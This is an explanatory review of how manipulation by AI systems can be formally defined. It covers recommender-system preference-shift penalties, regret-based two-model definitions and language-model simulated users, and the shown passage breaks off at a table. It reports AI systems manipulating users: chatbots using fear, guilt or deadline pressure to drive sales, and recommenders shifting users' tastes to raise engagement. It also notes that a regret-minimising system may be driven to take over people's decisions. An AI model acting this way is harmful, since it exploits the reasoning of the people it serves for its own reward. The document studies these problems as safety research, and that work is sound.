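# Simulated users built from language models as the human model in definitions of manipulation

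## Why a definition of manipulation needs a model of the user

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. Detecting it in AI systems, or training systems to avoid it, requires a more exact definition. Researchers developed the earliest formal definitions for recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, videos or products a person sees. These definitions compare what a system does to a person's beliefs or preferences with what would have happened otherwise, so they need a model of the person. For chatbots, researchers have begun to use a language model to play the user in a conversation, and they watch how its answers change. The usefulness of such a definition depends largely on how closely the simulated user behaves like a real one.

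### One conversation, two customers

A customer has picked out a laptop in an online shop. The shop's chatbot offers an extended warranty, and the customer replies that warranties are usually a waste of money. The chatbot answers that a new screen can cost a large part of the laptop's price, that people tend to think about warranties only after something has broken, and that the shop sells the warranty only at checkout. The customer types "ok, add it". Everything the chatbot wrote is true.

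Two different people could have had this exact exchange. Ruth travels with her laptop and has already broken two. She didn't know what screens cost, so she compares the repair bill with the price of the warranty, reads the terms and decides that it is worth having. Daniel keeps his laptop on a desk and has never damaged one. The thought of a broken screen makes him anxious, he feels rushed by the checkout deadline, and he never asks how often screens break. Most people would say that the assistant persuaded Ruth, and many would say that it manipulated Daniel, but the two cases can't be told apart from the transcript.

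Shops have a financial stake in such exchanges. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports that roughly 23 percent of consumers made an AI-assisted purchase in December 2025. Sales figures do not distinguish Ruth from Daniel either. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) points out that a recommendation tuned for sales can increase orders and still mislead the buyer, and that counting hedges and disclaimers does not show whether the buyer was misled.

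Experimental evidence suggests that words alone are a poor guide to their effect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to a model that argued for one side of a choice about public policy, investments or food supplements. The model had the same hidden goal with two groups of participants, but the researchers told it to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, with only one of them. In the policy conversations, a language model grader found such cues in 30.3% of replies with the instruction and 8.8% without it, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less movement towards the model's side,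 while disparaging other people was associated with more.

Those last associations are exploratory, since the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. The outcome measure also counts every change of mind, including Ruth's kind. Still, a threefold difference in manipulative wording with no clear difference in outcome is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify manipulation from the text alone. Akbulut and colleagues call manipulation "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon", meaning that it involves two parties.

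### Persuasion, manipulation and bounded rationality

Ruth's case is rational persuasion, which is influence through reasons and evidence that a person can examine and reject. At the other extreme is coercion, in which the influencer leaves the target only one acceptable option. Daniel could have refused without penalty, so nobody coerced him. Manipulation falls somewhere between the two, and philosophers have not agreed on what distinguishes it.

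The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, sorts most accounts into three families. The first holds that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, but if it includes any non-rational influence, it also covers dressing up for a job interview. The second treats manipulation as trickery that leaves the target with a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an excessive fear or attention to the wrong thing. This fits Daniel, who thought about the cost of a screen and not about the odds of breaking one. It does not fit nagging or peer pressure, where the target may see everything clearly. The third family treats manipulation as pressure short of coercion, though most of its defenders claim only that some manipulation works this way.

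The definition at the head of this section, with its phrase "bypassing or exploiting", is closest to a recent proposal by the philosopher Massimo Renzo. In his view, manipulators use a person's capacity to reason in order to spoil the result. The definition fits Daniel's case well. Nagging is a borderline case, because a parent who buys the phone to get some peace may have reasoned soundly.

Someone's reasoning can be exploited only if it has weaknesses. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s, in arguing against economic theory's perfectly rational agent, who has complete information, foresees the consequences of every option and can work out which is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* now applies the term to many theories that depart from that ideal. Here it means the limits of attention, memory, information and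 reasoning under which people decide, including systematic biases. A perfectly rational customer would already know the failure rate of laptop screens, so hearing about a broken one could not influence him. A formalism that models every user this way therefore cannot capture what happened to Daniel.

But biases do not affect every choice equally. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than of a 10% fatality rate, even though the two figures mean the same thing. People often weigh a possible loss more heavily than an equal gain (loss aversion), and value a thing more when they stand to lose it (the endowment effect), so a remark about breakage may have more effect once the laptop feels like the customer's own. In some experiments with small stakes or repeated choices, however, participants showed no loss aversion. Whether the assistant's remark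 exploits a bias therefore depends on the customer, the price and the timing.

### Four notions and two sides of a conversation

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the definitions in the literature and identifies four recurring notions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. The first two concern the system, and the last two concern the person.

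A system has an incentive to change people when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. If the shop rewards its assistant for warranty sales during training, an auditor can easily find the incentive without studying any customers. The auditor can use a causal influence diagram, a graph of how a system's actions, the environment and the reward affect one another. The system has an incentive to influence the customer if a path from action to reward runs through the customer's state. The auditor must also examine the training data, because a model can learn manipulative behavior by imitating text from the internet. An incentive alone is weak evidence of manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it.

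Requiring intent narrows the definition of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system when one can understand its behaviour as the product of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour serves an objective. This lets them distinguish systematic behaviour from accident without making claims about machine minds. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent, and some proposed methods require access to a system's world model and goals, which are not directly accessible in a language model.

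Benchmarks, meanwhile, judge what the system writes. *CogManip* (2026) gives rules for detecting 15 manipulation strategies in a model's written reasoning and replies. Under the rule for fabrication, for example, a model fabricates when it has no solid evidence in its reasoning and then presents specific false data to the user. This rule is sensible and needs no model of the user, but it would miss the warranty assistant, which stated nothing false.

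There is a reasonable case for defining manipulation without a model of the user, because some accounts treat manipulation as an attempt. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle described it as trying to get someone's beliefs, desires or emotions to fall short of the norms that govern them. On this view, a shop that instructs its assistant to frighten customers has done wrong even if no customer is frightened. This works tolerably well for human manipulators, but for AI systems it relies on intent, which nobody can yet measure. It also still needs some theory of the target. Lists of manipulative cues include appeals to fear because somebody believes that fear clouds judgement, so such a list is already a crude model of the user, one that treats everyone as the same average person.

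Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. They argue that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person assents to it and coercion if they do not. Guilt trips and nagging are a problem for this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, because their targets usually know what is happening. Covertness is also hard to measure. One can ask Daniel whether he noticed the assistant trying to influence him, but he may misunderstand how the assistant works, and the question itself may nudge him towards yes.

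Judging harm requires the most knowledge of the person. Carroll and colleagues discuss one account on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. To apply that to the warranty, one must know what Daniel would have done with his money, and how he would have felt about it, if the conversation had not included the action being judged.

Two years earlier, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, had proposed a definition for systems that act only by producing text. They call such an agent's communication manipulative if a person registers something from the agent and responds in a way that benefits the agent, and if that response results from at least one of these causes:

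- the person's rational deliberation has failed to come into play, because the agent bypassed it;
- the person has adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person is under pressure, facing a cost from the agent for not doing what it says.

Kenton and colleagues deliberately leave intent out of their definition because they doubt that it can be reliably ascribed to AI systems, and they think that an agent's behaviour can be manipulative without it. The benefit condition partly replaces intent by separating manipulation that the agent's objective encourages from plain error. Designers can usually check this condition because they know the objective. The definition also doesn't require harm to the person, and Kenton and colleagues concede that it may be too broad. It covers graphic anti-smoking pictures, and perhaps jokes and plot twists. They accept this because, from a safety point of view, they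 would rather know about all such behaviour.

Leaving intent out of the definition removes the quantity that is hardest to determine about the system, but the definition then depends more on facts about the person. It is easy to establish that the warranty sale benefits an assistant that earns reward for sales. The rest depends on the words "results from", which make a causal claim about why the customer said yes. Even when the assistant applies pressure, a transcript can show a threat without showing whether the threat is why the customer agreed.

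### Comparing the person with the same person

A causal claim of this kind implies a comparison. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024) describes how a shopping assistant could lead users to discover, or even acquire, a need and then offer a product to meet it, so that they buy more than they would have otherwise. Formal definitions make this comparison explicit by using the difference between the user's state under the system and a baseline to identify manipulation.

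Much of the vocabulary comes from work on recommender systems, particularly *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). It also applies to the shop, without any mathematics.

| Term | Meaning | In Daniel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Latent state | The user's preferences or beliefs, which the system cannot observe directly | How likely he thinks a breakage is, and what protection is worth to him |
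| Choice model | The assumed rule that links the latent state to what the user picks, says or does | How convinced or worried he must be before he types "ok, add it" |
| User model | The part of a formalism that says how the user's inner state changes and how the user acts on it | The choice model, plus an account of what the remark about screens does to his worry |
| Baseline | The course the user's state would have taken without the influence under study | His view of the warranty if the shop had merely listed its price and terms |
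| Induced shift | The change in the user's state under a given system, measured against the baseline | The additional worry, and willingness to pay, that the assistant produced |

The comparison requires predicting both the baseline and the user's state under the system. The baseline is a conversation that did not take place. The user's state cannot be observed directly even in the conversation that did, so we can infer Daniel's worry from his click only by assuming a rule that connects the two. A designer who wants to catch a manipulative system before release, as Carroll, Dragan and colleagues urge, also has to predict its effects on people who have not yet used it.

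Experiments with control groups avoid part of this problem. Akbulut and colleagues found, without a theory of belief, that the model influenced people more than the cards did in finance. But a control group gives only an average over many people, so it cannot show whether Daniel was manipulated. Researchers must also expose real people to the system first, and they cannot ethically run tests that would seriously harm participants.

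The result depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The customer's initial state is a simple baseline but mostly the wrong one, because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many of those changes are good. Reading a newspaper, for example, ought to change a reader's beliefs. In the warranty case, if the baseline is a shop that never mentions warranties, Ruth has a large induced shift, all of it from learning something true and useful. If the baseline is a plain statement of the repair costs and the terms, most of her shift disappears and Daniel's remains. That looks like the right result, but someone had to choose the baseline that produces it. Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty for recommenders, where "no recommender" might mean random posts, posts in chronological order, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

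Some of the shifts a system induces in its users are wanted. A program that teaches mathematics, for example, is meant to change what its students believe. A workable definition therefore needs a rule for which shifts count against the system, based on either how the shift happened or the state it left the person in. A developer can then subtract from the training reward a manipulation penalty proportional to the unwanted shift or the false beliefs that the user model predicts.

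### Simulated users

A fairly simple choice model can cover a recommender system's user, who picks an item from a list, but a customer in a chat can reply with anything, such as a question, a joke or a complaint about their last laptop. A simulated user is a language model, alone or with added structure, that plays the user in a conversation and can answer whatever the assistant writes. Developers already have a practical use for simulated users. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) examines whether language-model agents can play customers in order to evaluate a shopping assistant. The study's survey includes an item on whether the shopper worried that the assistant might manipulate them through sponsored recommendations.

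The weak point of simulated users is their fidelity, meaning how closely they match people on a stated measure. When Akbulut and colleagues generated synthetic dialogues in addition to the real ones, the rate of manipulative cues in the model's replies went up. They thought this was probably because synthetic participants interact differently from real ones. A poor simulated user can therefore distort the results both by reacting unlike a person and by drawing different behaviour out of the system under test.

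For a definition of manipulation, the simulated user has to match the real one in at least three respects, and a model could do well on one and badly on another. The first is bias. If loss aversion or a deadline sways Daniel, it has to sway the simulated Daniel to about the same degree, or the simulation will miss the influence the definition is meant to catch. The second is susceptibility, meaning which messages persuade and how strongly. An honest assistant will look dangerous if the simulated customer gives in to any fluent argument, and a manipulative one will pass if the simulated customer shrugs off fear. The third is belief updating. Over the several turns of a sales conversation, a person may resist, waver, concede a point and take it back. The induced shift depends on whether the simulated customer's beliefs change in a similar way. If it reaches Daniel's "ok, add it" through a different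 sequence of beliefs, the shop learns very little about Daniel.

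## The user model in recommender formalisms

A recommender's user mostly picks items from a list, so a few equations can describe the whole interaction. The 2022 paper by Carroll and colleagues uses such a description to model users' clicks and then to define a penalty in training. Much of this depends on one assumption about how people choose, which is doubtful because human rationality is bounded.

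### Why a recommender gains from changing its users

Platforms usually train recommenders to raise engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. A system can do this by finding items that suit the user better or by making the user easier to suit. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) repeats a point that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in 2019: a recommender predicts its users better if it makes them more predictable. Carroll and colleagues add that a platform may hold more content for some tastes than for others, and that strong tastes may bring more clicks than lukewarm ones.

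A system that tries to serve people but is unsure what they want can have a similar incentive. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered a system that can replace a person's behaviour with behaviour that serves other preferences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system sees a 2 percent chance that the new preferences are the person's real ones. The old preferences can yield at most 10 points. The new ones yield 1,000 because they are trivially easy to satisfy, and the changed person's behaviour scores 5 points by the old standard. Changing the person then has an expected value of 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 5 = 24.9 points, so the system gains by doing it even though it is 98 percent sure that the new preferences are wrong.

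Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) drew a recommender's incentive to influence its user as a causal influence diagram, which the 2023 review by Carroll and colleagues reproduces. In the diagram, today's posts affect later reward through the user's state, so a system that maximises the sum of its rewards has an incentive to influence the user. A "myopic" system, which maximises only the next click, does not, and some researchers have therefore proposed keeping recommenders myopic. But myopic systems can still push users in undesirable directions without any incentive to do so. Engineers also repeatedly retrain and retune these systems, and if they keep the versions that earn the most over the long run, the process can favour long-run influence.

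None of this shows how far a given system would shift its users, or in which direction. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), a thesis, uses artificial users to test systems whose rewards deliberately encourage manipulation. It aims only to show that such manipulation is feasible in principle, and does not claim to prove that platforms do this now. Estimating how far an ordinary recommender would shift its users requires a model of how users change.

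### Preferences, choices and a hidden state

Take a video app whose clips differ in only two respects, how much cooking and how much politics they contain. Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences at time $t$ as a vector $u_t$, which here is a pair of numbers, and the item the user picks as another vector $x_t$ of the same length. The engagement value of the item is the product of the two:

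$$\hat r_t(u_t) = u_t^{\top} x_t$$

For a user with preferences (0.8, 0.6), a pure cooking clip (1, 0) scores 0.8 and a pure political clip (0, 1) scores 0.6. The platform maximises this score, which does not measure how good the clip is for the user.

At each step the recommender shows a slate, $s_t$, which is a list of items, and the user picks one. The recommender chooses the next slate based on the history of slates and picks. Each user has a hidden state, $z_t$, which contains their preferences and anything else that affects their later behaviour, such as what they expect the feed to show next. The slate changes this state, and the probability of the next state, $P(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, s_t)$, depends on the current state and slate. This structure is a hidden Markov model, a chain of unobserved states that each produce an observation, here the user's pick.

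Earlier simulations of preference change wrote the rules for the hidden state by hand. Carroll and colleagues leave those rules unknown and try to learn them from data. The designer must still supply the choice model. In their experiments it is a standard formula from economics, the conditional logit:

$$P(x_t = x \mid s_t, u_t) \propto P(s_t = x)\, e^{\beta_c x^{\top} u_t}$$

The term $P(s_t = x)$ is the share of the slate that item $x$ takes up, and $\beta_c$ sets how consistently the user picks what they like best. If the slate is half cooking and half politics, the user above picks cooking about 55% of the time when $\beta_c$ is 1 and about 69% of the time when it is 4.

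Learning the choice model too would be better, but Carroll and colleagues argue that this is close to impossible without some other assumption. Baum-Welch, the best-known algorithm for learning both parts of a hidden Markov model at once, requires that the number of dimensions of the hidden state be known and that the state change linearly, and neither condition is likely to hold for people.

The logit formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls such models "noisily rational" and objects that they do not account for the systematic ways people depart from the best choice. This objection matters a great deal for manipulation because a noisily rational model cannot represent the effect of, for example, a countdown timer that makes a user click on things they don't much want. The model can explain one such click as noise, but repeated clicks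 imply under the model that the user likes those items. Armstrong and Mindermann give the same warning about advertising, where a system may show people manipulative ads and infer from their purchases that they really like the product.

### Learning how preferences move

To learn how preferences change, Carroll and colleagues train a neural network on records of past slates and clicks. The network reads a user's history and produces a probability distribution over the preferences the user will have at the next step. The choice model then combines this distribution with the next slate to give a probability for each item:

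$$P(x_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t+1}, x_{0:t}) = \sum_{u_{t+1}} P(x_{t+1} \mid u_{t+1}, s_{t+1})\, P(u_{t+1} \mid s_{0:t}, x_{0:t})$$

Training compares these probabilities with the item the user picked and adjusts the network to improve its predictions. The data record the user's clicks but not their preferences, so the network must learn to produce preferences from which the choice model predicts those clicks.

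The trained network can then stand in for users of a recommender that the platform has not yet released. It predicts a user's next preferences from their real history. The new recommender supplies a slate, and the program draws a click at random from the predicted probabilities, then adds the slate and the click to the history as if they had happened. Repeating this for many steps produces one possible future for that user. Averaging many such futures gives an estimate of how users' preferences would develop under the new recommender.

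A penalty needs more than a forecast, because existing users have already spent time with an old recommender and a forecast that begins today leaves out that system's effects on them. Carroll and colleagues therefore train a second network to infer a user's initial preferences from their later clicks, and a third to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. The resulting estimate of the user's baseline is rougher than the forecast, because the second network recovers only the initial preferences and not the rest of the hidden state.

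### Safe shifts and the penalty

The formalism does not try to say which changes in a person are bad. It names a few courses that the designer is willing to trust, calls them "safe shifts", and measures how far the induced course departs from them:

$$D(u^{\pi}_{0:T}, u^{\text{safe}}_{0:T}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x^{\pi}_t)^{\top} u^{\pi}_t - (x^{\pi}_t)^{\top} u^{\text{safe}}_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the recommender, $x^{\pi}_t$ is the item the user picks under it, $u^{\pi}_t$ is the preferences the user has developed under it, and $u^{\text{safe}}_t$ is the preferences the same user would have had on the safe course. For each item, the formula subtracts its value under $u^{\text{safe}}_t$ from its value under $u^{\pi}_t$. If the initial preferences serve as the safe course and the video app has moved the user from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.8), each political clip they pick adds 0.8 − 0.6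 = 0.2.

Each cooking clip the same user picks contributes −0.2, so $D$, unlike an ordinary distance, can be negative. This can happen when the recommendations suit the person's earlier preferences better than their current ones. A designer who minimises $D$ therefore aims for more than an absence of influence.

Carroll and colleagues use two safe courses for a user's preferences. One holds the initial preferences fixed, which they call "very crude". The other is the "natural preference shift", which would ideally be how preferences change in a user who could access and process all the content directly, without a recommender choosing a small part of it. No such user exists to supply data, so the formalism substitutes a user who receives random slates.

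Random slates are a weaker substitute for the all-seeing user than they seem, because they remove the recommender's agency without giving the user the knowledge that made the all-seeing user a good standard. Someone who would love a rare kind of documentary may never meet one in a random feed, so a good recommender that found one for them would be classed as causing an unnatural shift. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and that the method will therefore sometimes penalise harmless systems. In their 2023 review, they also concede that "natural" can hide a value judgement, since users left to themselves might become more polarised. *To Recommend or Not* (2022) addresses the general difficulty of finding a credible world without recommenders to compare with, and it too models such a world.

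The training objective subtracts both departures from engagement, with weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$. Because $D$ itself contains the engagement term, the expression simplifies. Up to a constant factor, the recommender maximises

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r_t(u^{\pi}_t) + \nu_1'\, \hat r_t(u_0, \pi) + \nu_2'\, \hat r_t(u^{\text{rnd}}_t, \pi)\right]$$

where $\hat r_t(u_0, \pi)$ is the value of the chosen item by the user's initial preferences and $\hat r_t(u^{\text{rnd}}_t, \pi)$ is its value by the preferences they would have had with random slates. Each new weight equals the old one divided by $1 - \nu_1 - \nu_2$. The penalty has become a reward for choosing items that three versions of the person would value: the present one, the earlier one and the one with the random feed. The experiments give the three equal weight, which corresponds to $\nu_1 = \nu_2 = 1/3$ in the original form.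 Later proposals for chatbot training also subtract a penalty of this general kind.

### The test on artificial users

Researchers cannot look up a real person's preferences to check an estimate of them, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on artificial users. These users were sets of equations rather than language models. The experimenters could read off their true preferences at any time, but the learned network had no access to the users' rules.

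Each preference and each item is one of 36 directions on a circle, spaced 10 degrees apart, so each choice has an engagement value between −1 and 1. Users start with preferences around 130 degrees. They choose by the logit formula, but their consistency, $\beta_c$, varies around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. A user near 270 degrees chooses more predictably and therefore yields more engagement, so a recommender can increase engagement by leading users there.

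The model of how users' preferences change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose their own tastes. At each step, a user drifts towards preferences that would be convenient given the feed they expect, while still giving most of the weight to their existing preferences. The experimenters built a bias into these expectations. Users overestimate whatever is common in the present slate, because they expect each topic's next share to be proportional to the cube of its present share, so someone who sees a feed with 60 percent politics expects about 77 percent next time.

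The experimenters generated 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, used 7,500 to train the networks and kept 2,500 to check them. They then trained recommenders, some myopic and others using reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over the whole sequence. In some runs they trained the recommender on the artificial users themselves, and in others only on the learned network, as a real platform would have to.

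Without a penalty, reinforcement learning drove users strongly away from their starting point and gathered them in one region. Under random slates, they stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other peak. The table gives totals per trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories. The last column is the learned network's estimate of the sum.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum | Sum as the network estimated it |
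|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 | – |
| Myopic, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 | – |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Reinforcement learning in the learned network, no penalty | 6.40 | −1.24 | −1.83 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Reinforcement learning in the learned network, penalty | 5.48 | 5.61 | 4.43 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

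Under exact evaluation, the penalty raised the summed score of reinforcement learning from 6.33 to 16.05 and cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. The higher sum is largely unsurprising, since the penalised system was trained on it. Users of the unpenalised system picked items that their earlier selves would on balance have slightly disliked (−0.08). Users of the penalised system picked items that their earlier selves would have valued more than their current selves did (6.21 against 5.28), which is the negative "distance" described above.

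Training the penalised recommender in the learned network worked nearly as well as training it directly on the artificial users, which is the more useful result for a platform. When tested on those users, the recommender trained in the network scored 15.52, and the one trained on them directly scored 16.05. Without the penalty, the score was 3.36.

The network was much less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It estimated a score of 8.91 for the unpenalised recommender, against a true score of 6.33, and 14.87 for the penalised one, against 16.05, so its estimate of the gap between them was only about three fifths of the real one. For the unpenalised recommender trained in the network, the estimate was more than double the true score (7.17 against 3.36). Some estimates even had the wrong sign. By the preferences users would have had with random slates, that recommender's items were worth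 −1.83, but the network's estimate was 1.48. Using the network to check whether people would have been against these recommendations would therefore have given the wrong answer.

The network did rank both penalised systems above both unpenalised ones, and Carroll and colleagues base their argument on this ordering. It ranked the wrong one of the two penalised systems slightly higher, but those two were close. A developer can therefore use such a model to choose between a clearly worse and a clearly better design, but it would be risky to use it to certify that a system's influence stays below a fixed limit. The errors also made every unpenalised system look safer than it was.

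The users in this experiment were themselves simulated. Carroll and colleagues say they designed the setting so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate, and they expect real people to have more complicated dynamics that also depend on beliefs about the world, not just about the feed. The experiment shows that the method can recover the true dynamics when they are a fairly simple set of equations and the designer already knows one of them.

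### What held-out clicks can reveal

On a real platform, the main way to check a user model is to train it on some of the click records and see how well it predicts the rest. Carroll and colleagues tested this check by giving the network a wrong choice model, in which $\beta_c$ varied around the circle differently than it did for the artificial users. The further the choice model was from the truth, the worse the network predicted held-out clicks. A designer could therefore compare several choice models on real click records and keep the one that predicts best.

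A model that predicts clicks well may still infer the wrong preferences. The logit formula depends on $\beta_c$ and $u_t$ only through their product, so a user with strong tastes who chooses carelessly can click exactly like a user with mild tastes who chooses carefully, and no amount of click data can distinguish them. The experiment avoids this problem by giving every preference vector the same length. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the more general problem that several beliefs about a user's preferences can imply the same choices. They report no trouble with it in practice, because the mathematical form they gave the network's output happened to favour the right answers, but nobody would know whether it did so with real people.

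Held-out clicks also come from recommenders the platform has already used, while the penalty depends on predictions about a recommender it has not used. The network that estimated users' trajectories under a different recommender did somewhat worse than the others, even with favourable data. Half of the training trajectories came from a recommender that showed the random feed 80 percent of the time, so the supposedly hypothetical baseline was well represented. A platform that has never shown anyone a random feed would have less suitable data.

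### Two models of the same user

The approach so far compares one person under two recommenders and interprets every click in the same noisily rational way. Another kind of definition compares two versions of the person under the same recommender, one with human limits and one that is better informed or more rational. Manipulation is the gap between what the two versions do, so this definition needs two user models.

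Armstrong and Mindermann stated an early version of this in an appendix. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which says what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour, perhaps badly. The behaviour is the policy $\dot\pi$. They measure the gap as regret, the value of the best possible behaviour minus the value of the actual behaviour, both by the person's own $R$:

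$$\text{Regret} = V^{*}_R - V^{\dot\pi}_R$$

An action by the system "overrides" a person's reward function when it puts the person in a situation where their behaviour has high regret. This definition distinguishes an informative advertisement from a manipulative one even if both lead to a sale. Suppose a laptop warranty costs 120 euros and is worth 40 to Daniel, who keeps his machine on a desk. His best choice is to decline, so buying it gives him a regret of 80. The warranty is worth 200 to Ruth, who breaks laptops, so she has zero regret if she buys it.

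Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out that the definition has no natural zero, so a system that merely fails to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding them. If the shop never mentions the warranty and Ruth goes home without one, her regret is also 80, and the silent shop looks as manipulative as the one that frightened Daniel. One repair is to count only the regret that the system adds to what the person would have had anyway. This fits the intuition, but it brings back the difficulties of choosing a baseline.

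If the system's task is to reduce regret and people are not fully rational, its best strategy is to take over their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann note that the formalism does not yet include a concept of mental integrity or self-determination.

Other work has built the two versions of the user in different ways. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, split the user into an impulsive self and a long-run self and treated the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones. The platform in their model wants the best for its users, so any failure comes from its mistaken idea of them. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019) instead varies how much users know. Its users are unsure how much they will enjoy each item, and the benchmark is the path they would follow without that uncertainty. Neither model needs a random feed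 as its standard, and the fully informed user of the 2019 model is close to the all-seeing user that Carroll and colleagues wanted but could not obtain.

The two-model form is most vulnerable where it separates wants from errors. When Daniel buys the warranty, he may have wanted it and acted sensibly, not wanted it and acted as badly as possible, or wanted nothing in particular and simply bought it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that explanations of all three kinds fit any observed behaviour perfectly, and that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because these absurd ones are among the simplest. If everything Daniel does is taken to be what he wants, his regret is always zero and nobody can manipulate him. More data on his behaviour will not settle which explanation is right, so the designer has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

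A list of human biases is not enough to model a user. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, changes what that person will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A usable model would have to specify the size of the effect for different people and circumstances.

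*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests supplying the missing assumptions with resource rationality, the theory that people make reasonably good use of limited time, memory and attention. Experimenters can use it to guess how someone will go wrong, then test those guesses. The theory also connects the two models by treating a person's preferences as how they would act if they were more thoughtful, reflective and informed. This seems more promising than a list of separate biases, but it still requires a judgement about what Daniel would want on reflection, and he might disagree with that judgement.

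A user might also want their preferences to change. A music app that helped a user learn to like opera, at the user's request, would trigger any penalty that treats present tastes as fixed. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* argues that a system must know people's meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. In their 2023 review, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people, for example, how much time they want to spend on Facebook next month, and perhaps asking again afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. They note that platforms have a conflict of interest over some of the answers.

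### Tests closer to real recommender data

The most direct attempt to measure the gap is *Understanding or Manipulation* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022), which tests whether recommenders win more clicks by understanding people better or by exploiting their bounded rationality. Before any recommendations, the researchers show an artificial user every item one at a time and record a score for each, so that no item looks better because of what appears beside or before it. These scores give the user's initial preferences and a set of favourite items. The researchers then collect training data with various starting recommenders, train the recommenders under test on it, and let them interact with the users. If clicks go up while the proportion of clicks on favourites goes down, the recommender is manipulating the user. A separate measure tracks how far the user's preferences move over time.

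The experiments used four environments, two with hand-written rules for the users and two with models of user behaviour fitted to data. More clicks generally went together with more manipulation. The most manipulative algorithms were those that could account for how items in a list affect each other. In one case the researchers traced the effect to comparison bias, in which people choose an item more readily when a similar but worse one is in the same list. Recommenders also tended to be more manipulative when their training data came from a more manipulative recommender, which is a concern for any platform that trains on its own logs.

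Carroll and colleagues criticise this work in their 2023 review for equating manipulation with any significant change in preference. The criticism seems right for the measure of long-term movement but less fair to the measure based on favourites. A decoy in the list teaches the user nothing about the item beside it, so a click that depends on the decoy is a reasonable candidate for exploited reasoning. The study is limited because, even in the data-driven environments, a model fitted to data generated the clicks and a model gave the one-by-one scores. If the fitted users were more or less prone to comparison bias than real people, the measured manipulation would be off by a corresponding amount.

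*The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2022), a field experiment on real people, found that recommendations raised consumption significantly beyond the effect of mere exposure. The extra consumption could come from learning that the item is good or from deferring to a label, and total consumption doesn't distinguish the two. In *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* (2024), Schedl, Lesota and colleagues ran three small experiments on recruitment and entertainment data, looking for particular biases such as the Ikea effect, in which people value things more if they had a hand in making them. They found evidence of such biases in the input data, in the recommendation models and in how users interacted with the systems. They also argue that some biases can be useful to the user if a recommender takes account of them, which is a reason not to treat every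 biased choice as harm.

Outsiders can sometimes study a recommender using public records. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) uses published Amazon book ratings as a proxy for user behaviour to test whether the recommender made it harder over the years for people to change their preferences. Its measure, Barrier-to-Exit, is meant to capture how much effort a user needs to move away from an established taste. The test uses real behaviour and needs no cooperation from Amazon. But the ratings show only what people did under Amazon's recommender, not what the same readers would have done without it or what better informed readers would have chosen.

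The companies have better data, but outside researchers rarely get access to it, and a firm has little reason to publish proof that its product manipulates people. Twitter released parts of its recommendation code but withheld the model weights, which Carroll and colleagues consider the most important component for auditing manipulation.

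## Putting a language model in the user's place

Carroll and colleagues could describe a recommender's user with one formula for how the user picks an item and a trained network for how the user's tastes change. When a language model plays the user instead, a system can be compared with a baseline in conversation in almost the same way, but the choice model is no longer a separate formula. It is implicit in the language model's weights.

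### From slates to messages

| Recommender formalism | Conversation | The warranty case |
|---|---|---|
| Slate of items | The assistant's message | The remark about the price of a new screen |
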